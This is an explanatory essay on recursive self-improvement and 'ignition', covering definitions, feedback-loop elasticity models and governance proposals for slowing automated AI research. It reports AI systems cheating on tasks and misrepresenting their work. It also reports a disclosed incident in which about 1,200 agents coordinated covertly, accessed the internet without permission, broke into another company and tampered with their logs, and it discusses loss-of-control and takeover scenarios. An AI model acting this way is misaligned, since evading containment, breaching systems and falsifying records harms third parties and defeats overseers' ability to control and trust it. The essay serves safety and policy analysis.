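# Recursive self-improvement and ignition as a route to AGI: what the terms mean and whether it can happen

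## How AI models are improved, and the idea that they could improve themselves

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems build more capable AI systems, with each generation's gains helping to produce the next. The idea goes back to the 1960s, when nobody knew how to build such machines. Today, AI companies' models write most of the code that goes into their successors. In September 2026, 22 researchers told governments to prepare for the possibility that AI development will start to speed itself up. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) argued in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that years of AI progress might then happen in months or less. Whether that could happen depends on how companies improve their models and how much of that work machines can take over.

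### How companies build a model

A frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers. Developers first pretrain the network by having it predict each next token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous quantity of text, much of it from the internet. After each batch of predictions, a training algorithm adjusts the numbers slightly to raise the probabilities the network gives to the correct tokens. Developers track progress by the loss, the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct token, so a lower loss means better predictions. A loss of 3.28 means that the model is on average about as uncertain as someone choosing among 27 equally likely tokens.

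Pretraining gives a model broad knowledge and makes it good at continuing text, but does little to make it solve problems methodically. Developers train it to do that afterwards, partly on demonstrations from human experts and increasingly by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at a task, such as a mathematics problem or a programming exercise, an automatic check scores each attempt, and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. Chan and colleagues credit this method with much of the recent progress in mathematics and coding. It also reduces the need for human-written training data. They cite a projection that after 2028 the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress, and they doubt that people can write useful demonstrations for systems that outperform them.

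In the remaining stage, evaluation, developers test the model on text it has not seen and on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. They use the results to decide which version to keep and what to fix next. They evaluate the model throughout development to catch mistakes before the end of a training run, which can last three months or more.

### What goes into a better one

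Improving a model takes ideas about what to change, code to implement the changes, training data, and computing power (compute). Compute has three uses. Training compute produces the model that a company will release. Experimental compute is used to test research ideas, usually by training smaller models with and without a given change and comparing them. Inference compute runs finished models for customers and, increasingly, for the company's own research.

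Most of the effort in improving AI models goes into finding out what works. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that experiments took about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, and final training runs only about 10%. It also cites an estimate that researchers' salaries made up around a third of the cost of training models.

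AI systems might take over that part. A system that can propose a change, write the code, run the experiment and read the result does a researcher's job, and the company can run as many copies as its inference compute allows. Chan and colleagues concentrate on software because a company can put an improved model to work on research almost at once, whereas better chips require factories and data centres that take years to build.

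### Algorithmic efficiency

Researchers measure progress in software by algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. If a new method reaches the same capability with half the compute, efficiency has doubled.

The standard illustration uses GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. According to Cunningham and colleagues, better algorithms cut what it takes to reach GPT-2's pretraining loss by a factor of about 700 between 2019 and 2026. That works out at roughly 2.5-fold a year, sustained for seven years. (They state the figure in training time, which stands in here for compute.)

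Other estimates for models of this size are lower. Willison (2026) quotes Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, who compared the original training cost of about $43,000 with the $73 that a slightly better model cost in January 2026. This 600-fold fall in cost is partly due to cheaper hardware. *measuring the dark energy of ai progress*, an online analysis by a researcher in the field, puts the fall in hardware prices alone at around tenfold by 2024. The same analysis finds a gain of only about 30-fold from 2019 to 2026 when the training data stay fixed, and about 300-fold when better data and better use of data are included. The 700-fold estimate is therefore at the high end, and the gain it credits to "better algorithms" includes a good deal from better data.

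Frontier models show similar gains. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) points out that OpenAI's GPT-5 used around a fifth of the training compute of Grok 4, a rival model released a month earlier, and performed about as well.

However, the gains from better algorithms depend partly on how much compute a developer has, which matters for any claim that software could improve rapidly on a fixed stock of chips. An earlier study had credited algorithms with a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) removed key innovations one at a time from small models to measure the effect of each. From these experiments and the wider literature, they could account for a gain of less than 100-fold at small scale. Some of the most valuable inventions, notably the transformer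 architecture behind today's language models, help mainly when the developer also has a lot of compute, so a single number for algorithmic efficiency doesn't show how much the gain depends on scale.

### Verifiers

Every step so far relies on a verifier, which is anything that checks whether an output, or a proposed change to a model, is good. Some verifiers are much more trustworthy than others.

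A proof checker is a program that goes through a formal mathematical proof line by line and accepts it only if each step follows from the ones before. It is almost perfectly reliable at this narrow task, but it cannot check whether the theorem is interesting or whether the formal statement captures what the mathematician meant.

An automatic test is a weaker guarantee. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition, contestants use eight Nvidia H100 processors to train a small language model to a loss of 3.28 on a fixed set of text as quickly as possible. Time and loss determine the winner, so no judge has to understand the winning idea. The first entries took 45 minutes. *Aster* (2026) describes an AI system of the same name that cut the record from 96.8 seconds to 95.2, mostly by tidying up how the program moves data through memory.

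But a contestant can also satisfy a test by tampering with it. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025), which asks AI systems to reproduce earlier records, includes instructions not to change the training files, the validation files or the amount of text used for validation. Even an honest win can mislead, because the test measures speed on one small model and researchers want to know what will help a large one. The competition produced Muon, a training method that a Chinese developer later used for its large model Kimi K2, but the competition's founder has said that some of the other tricks will probably not work on bigger models.

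Some questions need the judgement of a person or another model, such as whether a research direction is promising, whether an experiment supports its conclusion, or whether a long report is honest. Judges are slow and make mistakes, and a well-written wrong answer can fool them. Chan and colleagues note that current AI systems sometimes cheat on tasks and misrepresent their work. Human attention is already running short. Dawn Song, one of Chan's co-authors, said that monitoring AI agents now requires AI, as quoted from The Wall Street Journal by Jeong Seung-pil (2026) of the Korean outlet iNews24.

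Research is easy to automate when its results can be checked reliably with little time or compute. So Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help more with tasks such as making a finished model run faster, where a test gives a quick answer, than with designing new architectures, where a fair test may take a lot of compute. If only a person can judge whether a change is an improvement, the process cannot go faster than that person can judge the changes.

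### Good's ultraintelligent machine and Yudkowsky's seed AI

The British mathematician I. J. Good published the classic argument in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, such a machine could design better machines than people can, including machines better than itself, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

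The argument relies too heavily on the word "unquestionably". Even if a machine can design a better successor, we don't know how much better the successor will be or how long the next step will take. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, progress could slow down even with brilliant machines doing all the work. Cunningham and colleagues raise this objection and add that a shortage of some other input could also slow progress.

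Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, shifted attention from the finished machine to the starting point. His "seed AI" need not surpass anyone at first, but it must be able to understand and modify its own design and, above all, improve its ability to make further improvements. Engineers can run an optimising compiler, a program that turns human-written code into efficient instructions for a processor, on its own source code to get a faster compiler. Repeating the process gains nothing, because the faster version applies the same optimisations. A seed AI, by contrast, would get better at finding optimisations in each round, so it could find new ones in the next. Cunningham and colleagues credit Yudkowsky's writings of 2001 and 2008 with popularising the term "recursive self-improvement", and perhaps with coining it.

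A language model consists mainly of numbers set by training, and improving it usually means running experiments and training again, which is not much like a program rewriting its own source code. AI systems now do some of that work, which has revived the old argument that they could improve themselves. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes two views of this change. Some observers see the early stages of Good's feedback loop, while others see better tools for people to use, much as programming languages replaced machine code and spreadsheets replaced paper. Opinion has moved towards the first view. According to Dong Jing of the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, Hinton wrote in October 2026 that the idea was old but that many leading researchers had only recently come to believe it might happen soon.

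### Why the speed of progress is a danger

The paper by Chan and colleagues is the most prominent statement of that worry. Its authors include Turing Award winners Hinton and Bengio, OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. They wrote in a personal capacity, according to Stan (2026), in *The window for action may close*. They consider the evidence for an explosion preliminary and sometimes mixed, and base their argument on how much is at stake.

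Much of their concern is that laws, safety tests and physical defences would not speed up to match AI research. If research sped up tenfold, a year's progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. Their clearest example is from biology, where AI could help design both viruses and vaccines. A virus copies itself and spreads unaided, while a vaccine has to be manufactured, distributed and given to people one at a time. If the same AI systems arrived over twenty years, there would be time to build the defences first. Defence would not necessarily fall behind in every field, since in computer security both attack and defence might move at machine speed.

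The authors also fear that people would lose control of the systems themselves. As researchers hand over more of the work, they have fewer chances to notice problems and eventually lose the expertise to recognise them. A model with aims its developers did not intend could then corrupt the training of its successors. The authors write that, at the extreme, loss of control could end in human extinction. They cite an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026. About 1,200 of its agents, which were supposed to be working on security tests in isolation from one another, coordinated over a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with the records of their actions. The agents were not building other agents, but the incident shows that containment at a leading company can fail.

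Their remaining fear is that one group of people could gain too much power over the rest. States, companies and branches of government can check each other only while none of them can vastly outthink the others. A country with a modest lead in AI might turn it into a decisive one within months, and rivals who saw this coming might attack first.

Chan and colleagues concede that the change could be gentler. AI might become superhuman at mathematics or hacking long before it is superhuman in general. Laboratory experiments and supply chains would still take time, and AI could also speed up safety research.

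An international group of scientists had already proposed a red line in 2024: no AI system should improve itself or other AI systems without explicit human approval and assistance. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) objected that nobody had said what would make such approval meaningful. Chan and colleagues are more specific. They want governments to consider requiring companies to report how much of their AI research is automated, how fast their models are improving and how they divide spending between staff and compute. They also suggest that outside auditors could work inside the companies, as resident inspectors do at American nuclear plants.

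They also want governments to be able to slow the process down. Governments could set safety conditions for continuing development, pause particular research workloads in data centres, or cap how much capabilities may grow in a given period. GovAI, the research institute where Chan works, describes this cap as a speed limit. International agreements would need ways to check compliance, since no country will hold back if it suspects that others are pressing ahead. Because an explosion would happen too fast for normal policymaking, governments would have to write their emergency plans and build their defences against biological attack beforehand. The authors acknowledge that a government could abuse the power to slow AI research by using it against every company except the one it favours.

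## What recursive self-improvement and ignition mean

A red line or speed limit on recursive self-improvement is useful only if an inspector can tell when a company has crossed it, but researchers do not agree on what the term covers. Cunningham and colleagues complain that people use it in several ways, often inconsistently. By the loosest definition, recursive self-improvement has been happening since humans made the first tools, while by the strictest, nobody has yet built a system capable of it.

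### The definitions in use

The loosest definition covers any technology that contributes to its own improvement. Smiths used iron hammers to make better hammers, and engineers design new computer chips with software that runs on the previous generation of chips (an example from Chan and colleagues). By this standard, AI has been improving itself for decades. But because the definition also covers metalworking, the fact that AI meets it is no reason to expect anything unusual.

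Other broad definitions specify how the loop works. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes a loop in which AI speeds up AI research, and the resulting progress lets developers run faster, more numerous and perhaps more capable AI systems, which speed up research again. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord describes a chain in which one AI creates a second, which creates a third, each better at AI research than the last. His definition covers both a system that edits its own files and one that builds an entirely new system.

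An older tradition asks for more than a chain of better systems. It goes back, according to *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), to Yudkowsky's seed AI, whose capacity to improve itself has to grow as well. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, puts the requirement as getting "better at getting better", and separates three levels:

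- **Self-modification** changes a program without making it more capable. Some computer viruses rewrite their own code to escape detection.
- **Self-improvement** makes a program better within a fixed design, and the gains soon shrink. Yampolskiy puts the compiler that optimises itself at this level, with gains of perhaps 20%, then 3%, and eventually nothing.
- **Recursive self-improvement** can replace the program's whole method with a different one, and do so many times, with each version better than the original at producing successors. In 2015 Yampolskiy knew of no working example.

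Yampolskiy adds that a truly recursive system, in theory, escapes diminishing returns. That condition is better left out of the definition, because whether returns diminish is the main point in dispute. With it included, nobody could call a system recursive until it had kept improving for a very long time.

Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, state the same idea in a form that fits today's AI agents. They write one round of improvement as *X*ₖ₊₁ = *I*ₖ(*X*ₖ; Φₖ). *X*ₖ is version *k* of whatever is being improved, such as the model or the software around it, and Φₖ is the feedback on how well it did. *I*ₖ is the "improver", the mechanism that proposes, evaluates, selects and applies changes. Improvement is ordinary when only *X* gets better, and recursive when *I* does too. Liu and colleagues point out that a series of ever better agents does not show that improvement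 is recursive, because a fixed improver can also produce such a series for a while.

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) distinguishes bounded self-refinement from open-ended recursive self-improvement. In the bounded kind, a system improves against a fixed outside standard, such as a test suite. In the open-ended kind, it also changes the criteria for improvement or the mechanism that produces it, and no fixed standard anchors the process. Nearly all of the 1,250 papers surveyed concern the bounded kind. Under this definition, a laboratory with no human staff that spent years lowering the same loss on the same text would not qualify as open-ended recursive self-improvement, though most people would say that AI there was improving itself.

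AI companies tend to define recursive self-improvement by how much of the work AI does. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), Marina Favaro and Jack Clark define it as an AI system capable of designing and developing its own successor fully autonomously. They wrote that Anthropic had not reached this point and that it was not inevitable. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) gives a slightly weaker definition, in which AI can repeatedly help build more powerful successors with minimal human guidance. Neither definition covers whether progress would speed up.

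Cunningham and colleagues mostly set the disputed term aside and define narrower ones. *Automatability* means that AI can autonomously make technological improvements at least as good as those of human researchers, at the same cost. A system that did equally good research at ten times the price would not qualify. A company with a system that met the standard could still employ researchers, because of regulation or slow organisational change. *Self-sustaining acceleration* means that AI systems are enough to speed up AI progress while human labour, compute and other outside inputs stay fixed. An *intelligence explosion*, in their usage, means that AI capabilities go to infinity in finite time.

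That last definition is much stricter than the one Chan and colleagues use, which is years of progress compressed into months or less. If the first doubling of capability takes 12 months and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into 24 months. No real machine could do this, so a model that predicts it must leave out some limit that would eventually apply. If the doublings instead take 12 months, 6, 4, 3 and so on (12 divided by 1, 2, 3, 4), progress still keeps getting faster, but capability is finite at every date. Ord argues that people have neglected this second kind of growth, and that infinite growth in finite time requires the generation time, the time for one trip round the loop, to shrink rapidly towards zero. Both paths would be intelligence explosions in Chan and colleagues' looser sense, as would a burst that packed ten years of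 progress into one year and then stopped.

### Ignition

Ignition is the point at which an AI system can repeatedly use added compute to make itself more capable, without human research work. The term is not standard in AI research, and nobody is recognised as having introduced it with this meaning.

Favaro and Clark describe a similar idea, a future in which AI systems build their successors and the pace of progress depends only on how much compute is available and how quickly the systems find more efficient ways to use it. Yampolskiy quotes a much older version from the mathematician John von Neumann, in work published in 1966. Von Neumann thought that machines which build other machines have a "critical size". Each machine below that size builds something simpler than itself, while each machine above it can build something more complex and capable, and the process "can become explosive".

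Self-improving AI can be compared to two processes in physics. The first is the chain reaction in a nuclear pile, where atoms that split release neutrons, which can split further atoms. AI Impacts' *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* explains how Yudkowsky applied this to AI. Adding fissile material does little until the pile reaches a critical mass, and then the chain reaction runs much faster than the people who built the pile can act. Adding intelligence might likewise do little until it reached a critical level and set off a chain reaction of improvements. The second is fusion ignition, when a plasma's own reactions produce enough heat to keep it hot. The operators can then switch off the outside heating, but the plasma still needs fuel. In AI, human research work corresponds to the heating and compute to the fuel, so fusion is the better comparison for a system that no longer needs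 researchers but still needs chips and electricity.

Both comparisons fail because improvements to AI differ from one another, each may make the next harder to find, and nobody has an agreed unit for counting them. Neutrons are interchangeable, and physicists can measure how many further fissions each fission causes. The idea of a critical level of intelligence is also doubtful. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, argues that the threshold depends on the whole research process rather than on any particular level of intelligence, so two companies with equally capable models could be on opposite sides of it.

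### Who does the work, and whether each gain enlarges the next

The definitions conflate autonomy, which is whether people still do any of the research, with amplification, which is whether each gain in capability leads to a larger or smaller gain afterwards. The answer to one question doesn't determine the answer to the other, and most definitions settle only one.

| Definition | Must AI do the research without people? | Must gains build on each other? |
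|---|---|---|
| Technology that contributes to its own improvement | No | No |
| Improvement of the capacity to improve | No | The ability to improve must grow, though progress may still slow |
| AI that designs and develops its successor (Anthropic) | It must be able to | No |
| Automatability (Cunningham and colleagues) | It must be able to, at equal cost | No |
| Self-sustaining acceleration (Cunningham and colleagues) | No, but human labour must not grow | Yes |
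| Intelligence explosion, strict sense | No | Yes, without limit |
| Ignition | It must be able to | No, but they must keep coming |

Burtsev gives amplification a number, by analogy with the reproduction number of an epidemic:

*R* = χ*a* / σ

Here *a* is how much a small gain in AI's research ability would raise later research productivity if nothing got in the way. The factor χ, between 0 and 1, is the share of that benefit that reaches the next system after testing, training and integration. The denominator σ is how much harder the same gain makes further progress. Suppose a small improvement could raise research productivity by 6%, half of this reaches the next system, and the next improvement becomes 2% harder to find. Then *R* is 3/2, or 1.5, and gains grow from one development cycle to the next. If the difficulty rises by 4% instead, *R* is 0.75 and gains shrink with each cycle.

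The formula includes neither autonomy nor speed. Burtsev stresses that χ can be high in a laboratory full of people, provided they evaluate and adopt the AI's contributions efficiently. A highly autonomous laboratory can have a low χ if its results keep failing evaluation or never make it into the successor. In Burtsev's basic model, extra money, compute or staff makes everything happen faster but leaves *R* unchanged. A company can therefore make rapid progress with *R* below one, and a company that has just passed one may look no different from its competitors, so rapid gains on benchmarks are weak evidence of whether *R* is above or below one.

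Autonomy and amplification can occur separately. A laboratory with no human researchers would have autonomy without amplification if each generation of models improved by less than the one before. A laboratory where a fixed staff of a hundred chose every research direction would have amplification without autonomy if each new model raised the staff's output by more than the last one did. Cunningham and colleagues criticise the common assumption that full automation is enough for self-sustaining acceleration. It is equally unsafe to assume that acceleration requires full automation, because their definition holds human labour fixed, but not necessarily at zero.

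### Hard cases

A careless definition of ignition would include an ordinary training run. Once engineers start the run, a program may turn an enormous amount of compute into capability for three months without human intervention. But people did the research beforehand, when they wrote the training recipe, and the model contributes nothing to its own design. Yampolskiy rules out such cases because a system that only receives more memory or a faster processor gets no better at improving itself. To qualify, it would have to engineer a faster type of memory rather than acquire more of the type it already has.

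A short script that started a larger training run whenever new chips arrived could repeatedly turn added compute into capability, with no human work, until the training text ran out. To exclude the script, we have to compare the system with what the old recipe would have achieved on the same chips. We give one batch of compute to the latest human recipe, scaled up, and an equal batch to the AI system, which decides what to change. If the system's successor is no better than the scaled-up model, the system has done no useful research. If it is better, and the successor wins the same comparison in the next round, the case for ignition starts to look serious. Repetition matters because a single win could come from one lucky idea, or from knowledge that people had already published but not yet applied.

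AlphaGo Zero, the Go program DeepMind announced in 2017, is a stronger candidate for recursive self-improvement. It started from the rules and learned entirely by self-play, which Chen and colleagues define as training in which a model generates its own tasks or opponents. Stronger play produced better games to learn from, which produced stronger play, and no person had to supply examples or judge moves. Gains therefore fed later gains, which satisfies the requirement of repetition. But its skill was confined to Go. Its learning algorithm remained the one people had given it, and no amount of skill at Go would have helped it write a better one. One could say that it ignited in Go, but ignition in the sense used here requires the growing capability to include the work of AI research: choosing what to try, writing the code, running the experiment and judging the result. It need not include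 every kind of work that people do, so ignition is a lower bar than AGI.

Some agents rewrite only their own scaffolding (or harness), which is everything around the model that turns it into an agent, such as its instructions, tools, memory and the code that decides what it does next. An agent can edit its scaffolding directly because it is text and code, and Chen and colleagues call this the most concrete form of an agent rewriting itself. If the new scaffolding makes the agent better at rewriting scaffolding, the process is recursive by the definition of Liu and colleagues. But the underlying model stays the same. I expect a real but limited gain, because better tools and instructions can help the agent make fuller use of the model, but at some point there will be little left to improve this way.

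Yampolskiy also sorts systems by how many fundamental improvements they can make, and the most trivial case is a system that can make only one.

The definitions differ most on a fully automated laboratory whose progress slows. It meets Anthropic's definition of recursive self-improvement but fails the test for self-sustaining acceleration. Whether it has ignited depends on how fast the gains shrink. If the first generation gains 10 points and each later gain is nine-tenths of the one before, the total approaches 100 points, and the laboratory does useful work for dozens of generations. If each gain is instead a tenth of the one before, the total never reaches 12 points, nearly all from the first generation. Both laboratories run without people and both slow down, but only the first has ignited in any interesting sense. A definition of ignition therefore has to exclude an early plateau without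 requiring acceleration. The boundary is a matter of degree, but a reasonable minimum is that the system keeps improving well past the point where its human-written starting recipe would have needed new ideas from people.

A process that starts with strong amplification may not keep it. In one version of Burtsev's model, research within a given approach gets harder without limit as it nears the best that approach can do, so *R* eventually drops below one. A new approach could raise the ceiling and restart the process.

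A human-AI laboratory whose progress accelerates has not ignited, because people still do part of the research. Favaro and Clark think AI companies are probably heading for something like this, with AI doing most of the development while people set directions and judge results. Yampolskiy would class it as indirect recursive improvement, since the people involved do not themselves become more intelligent. The difference may matter little for the dangers that worry Chan and colleagues, because laws and vaccines would fall behind just as quickly if a few hundred people were still choosing the experiments. A rule that applied only when no human researchers remained would not cover such a laboratory.

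A system that turns compute into mathematical proofs might work for years without help and settle important questions, yet be unchanged at the end. It is autonomous, and more compute gives more results, but the results are theorems, not a more capable system. That changes if somebody trains the system on the proofs that pass a proof checker. The loop then resembles AlphaGo Zero's, and the same question arises of whether skill in one field carries over to AI research.

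### What the "self" is

Yampolskiy points out that if a program replaces most of its code with each generation, it is unclear what has improved *itself*. He suggests avoiding the puzzle by reading RSI as "recursive source-code improvement". That reading fits language models badly, since most of their capability comes from their trained weights. Ord takes a simpler approach, in which a wholly new successor counts as long as the chain of systems continues, each helping to build the next.

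Burtsev draws a wider boundary that includes the models and the researchers, computing facilities, evaluation procedures and organisations that produce the next generation. This is the right boundary for measuring amplification, because an improvement has to pass through all of these before it can help with the next one. It is too wide for judging autonomy, because a laboratory that includes its human staff has always improved itself, as any organisation can.

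The boundary may even have to include several companies, because they hire each other's staff, read each other's papers and reuse each other's software. In Burtsev's extended model, two similar laboratories might each have an *R* of 0.7 from their own work. If improvements at each one also contribute 0.4 to the other, the pair together has an *R* of 1.1. Gains then amplify across the pair although neither laboratory could sustain this alone, so an auditor who inspected each one separately would not detect it.

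Salvaggio (2026) takes a more sceptical view of the "self" in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*. A swarm of AI agents usually consists of many copies with the same training. Salvaggio argues that if they learn only from one another, the result may be like placing a microphone in front of its own loudspeaker, where the sound builds into noise. Improvement needs varied input, and something has to supply and revise the signal that defines what counts as better. This is a serious objection to a loop that contains only a model and its own output, but a weaker one to an automated laboratory, because experiments provide information that the model did not already contain. The laboratory's choice of experiments could still become repetitive, and the measurements alone would not show which experiments were worth running.

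### What "autonomous" leaves to people

Chen and colleagues distinguish three arrangements by how much people review. In the first, a person reviews every change. In the second, an automatic signal evaluates the changes, while people audit the outcomes and decide what to deploy. In the third, the system generates, validates and applies its own improvements with no human review. Even in Anthropic's scenario of full recursive self-improvement, people still have a role, mostly overseeing the process and verifying its results.

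People can stay involved after ignition as long as the loop does not depend on them for research. Someone who can stop an automated laboratory is not doing its research, but someone who decides which model is better is doing research, because the loop cannot continue without that decision. In August 2026, according to Axios, people still chose the research goals, validated the results and oversaw the computing infrastructure. AI would have to take over the first two jobs before ignition, but people could still oversee the infrastructure.

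People would still make the chips, at least at first. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes three feedback loops. In the software loop, AI develops better training algorithms, synthetic data and ways to use compute when a model runs. In the chip technology loop, AI does the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build more chips. An intelligence explosion might involve the software loop alone, the software and chip technology loops, or all three.

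Ignition needs only the software loop. A system could ignite in data centres that people built and supplied, and might not need new chips. If it found a way to run itself with half the compute, the same chips could run twice as many copies, which would have much the same effect on research as adding inference compute. Experiments that train other models might still need as much compute as before, so not every part of the research would double.

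The most extreme case is an AI population that can sustain itself without people. Ajeya Cotra, who edits the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, proposed this as a clearer milestone than AGI. AI would reach it if, were every person to die suddenly, AI systems and the machines they control could go on making copies of themselves indefinitely. They would have to repair power plants, mine quartz, manufacture chips and construct buildings to house the chips. They would also need control of enough robots and factories, so the milestone depends on what people have deployed as well as on what AI can do.

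An ignited system could fall far short of this, since it might design excellent successors and still shut down within days of the last maintenance worker's death. Conversely, a self-sufficient population could in principle copy itself for centuries without becoming more capable. Cotra expects it would improve rapidly, but leaves this out of the definition to keep the threshold minimal. In early 2026, Cotra thought such a population might exist within five years, and more likely than not would within ten.

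## The argument for explosive improvement and the condition it depends on

An AI system could ignite, improving itself again and again without human research work, and still improve slowly. The argument that it would improve explosively, and become generally intelligent in the process, needs five premises:

1. AI systems can do all the work of AI research.
2. The extra research outruns diminishing returns, so progress speeds up even as improvements get harder to find.
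3. No input that stays fixed, such as compute, stops the loop.
4. The systems can tell real improvements from false ones.
5. Gains in AI research carry over to general capability.

Any one of these conditions can fail while the others hold. An automated laboratory might use up the easy ideas faster than its researchers improve, or have plenty of ideas but too few chips to test them. It might adopt changes that raise a model's test scores without making the model better. Or it might become very good at training language models cheaply while making little progress in medicine or law.

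Good went almost straight from the first premise to the conclusion, although a better machine may be only slightly better. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) quotes the philosopher David Chalmers on the missing step, which Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis: if a system becomes more intelligent by some amount, the systems it can design become more intelligent by the same amount. Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine doesn't guarantee this. Suppose the first machine designs a successor that is 10% better, which designs one 5% better, then 2.5%, and so on. Each machine is better than the one before, but the improvements add up to only about 21% over the first machine.

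Economists have reached a similar conclusion about growth of the whole economy. Trammell and Korinek review work on AI that can do essentially all jobs and find that machines able to produce more machines would be enough to raise the growth rate dramatically. Automating research would speed up that transformation but might not cause it alone.

### Elasticity and the Jones model

In the model of Cunningham and colleagues, extra research more than offsets diminishing returns if a certain elasticity exceeds 1. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output caused by a 1% change in one input while the other inputs stay the same. If 1% more researchers make 0.5% more discoveries, the elasticity of discoveries to researchers is 0.5. A constant elasticity works as an exponent, so ten times as many researchers would make 10^0.5, or about 3.2, times as many discoveries.

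Cunningham and colleagues start from a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. *A* is the level of technology, in this case algorithmic efficiency, and *Ȧ* ("A-dot") is the amount by which it rises per unit of time. *Ȧ* depends on the amount of research labour and on *A* itself. Past discoveries can speed up research by giving researchers better tools, or slow it down because the easy ideas have gone. Ord gives the model in its usual form:

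*Ȧ* = δ *L*^λ *A*^(1−β)

*L* is the number of researchers and δ is their productivity. The exponent λ is at most 1 because researchers working at the same time partly duplicate each other's work. β is above zero because ideas get harder to find. The elasticity of *Ȧ* with respect to *A* is 1 − β.

If β is 0.5, a 1% rise in *A* raises *Ȧ* by 0.5%. Progress is faster, but the growth rate, *Ȧ*/*A*, has fallen by about 0.5%. The growth rate rises only if a 1% rise in *A* raises *Ȧ* by more than 1%, which requires an elasticity above 1. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the elasticity is well below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, so steady progress has required an ever larger research effort.

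### The core feedback loop

The researchers in Jones's model are people, and better technology doesn't directly produce more of them, whereas better AI can directly add to the research workforce. Cunningham and colleagues add a variable *C* for AI capability, which rises with algorithmic efficiency and training compute, and let *C* contribute to research alongside human labour. This creates the core feedback loop, in which better algorithms make AI more capable and more capable AI finds better algorithms faster.

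The strength of the loop is the product of the elasticities along it. If a 1% gain in efficiency raises capability by 0.5%, and each 1% of capability speeds up discovery by 0.6%, then a 1% gain in efficiency speeds up discovery by 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3% through this route. The direct effect of past discoveries on new ones, which Jones's model already contained, comes on top. The total elasticity is the sum of the two, and progress accelerates by itself if

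(elasticity of *Ȧ* to *A*) + (elasticity of *Ȧ* to *C*) × (elasticity of *C* to *A*) > 1

If the total elasticity *E* is constant, *Ȧ* is proportional to *A*^*E*, so the growth rate *Ȧ*/*A* is proportional to *A*^(*E*−1). As *A* rises, the growth rate falls if *E* is below 1, stays constant if *E* is 1, and rises if *E* is above 1.

In a hypothetical case with a direct effect of 0.5, the total is 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.8. A tenfold gain in efficiency then lowers the growth rate to 10^(−0.2), or about 63%, of what it was. If AI capability mattered twice as much to research, 1.2 would replace 0.6 and the total would be 1.1. The same tenfold gain would then raise the growth rate by about 26%.

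These changes look modest, but they accumulate. If efficiency starts out tripling each year and the elasticities never change, the equation gives these times:

| Total elasticity | Growth rate after a tenfold gain | Years to a tenfold gain | Years to a ten-billion-fold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 63% of the original | 2.7 | 450 |
| 1.0 | unchanged | 2.1 | 21 |
| 1.1 | 126% of the original | 1.9 | 8 |

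In the bottom row, the equation gives infinite efficiency after about nine years, so it must stop being accurate before then. The first tenfold gain takes two to three years in every case, so an observer could easily mistake one case for another early on.

AI might be doing all of the research in any of these rows, which is why "unquestionably" doesn't follow from automation. Replacing every researcher with a machine may speed up progress immediately, perhaps by a lot, but whether progress then accelerates or slows depends on the elasticities.

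The condition does not depend on how AI capability is measured, so it can be used even though nobody has an agreed unit. If we replaced *C* with its square, a 1% gain in efficiency would raise the new measure by 1% instead of 0.5%, but each 1% of the new measure would speed up discovery by only 0.3% instead of 0.6%. The product is 0.3 either way. Researchers need to know how much a given gain in efficiency speeds up the search for the next one, and they can in principle estimate that without settling what intelligence is. A rough calibration by Cunningham and colleagues puts the loop below the threshold but rising. It estimates that today's models add about 9% to research productivity per unit of capability, while 15% would be needed.

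### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

Yudkowsky had posed the same problem in 2013 without the equations. An AI system can use its thinking to get more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms, all of which let it do more thinking that it can use in the same way. Yudkowsky called the gains from this process "returns on cognitive reinvestment" and treated their size as the central open problem. He set aside claims that a result such as Gödel's theorem rules out an intelligence explosion.

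To compare the possible answers, Yudkowsky borrowed the number *k* from nuclear physics, where it is the average number of further neutrons that one neutron leads to. If *k* is below 1, self-improvement fizzles out. The argument for a fizzle is that most problems in computer science need exponentially more computing power for each equal gain in performance, so *w* units of work yield an improvement of only log(*w*), and reinvesting that improvement adds almost nothing. For example, 1,000 units of work yield an improvement of 6.908 (using natural logarithms), and adding those 6.908 units to the original 1,000 raises the improvement only to 6.915.

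A *k* slightly above 1 produces what Yudkowsky called combustion. The world economy already has many intelligent agents who use their discoveries to make more, and it has grown roughly exponentially for many decades. Thinking machines might raise the growth rate but leave growth roughly exponential, especially if any single AI system contributes little compared with everyone else's research.

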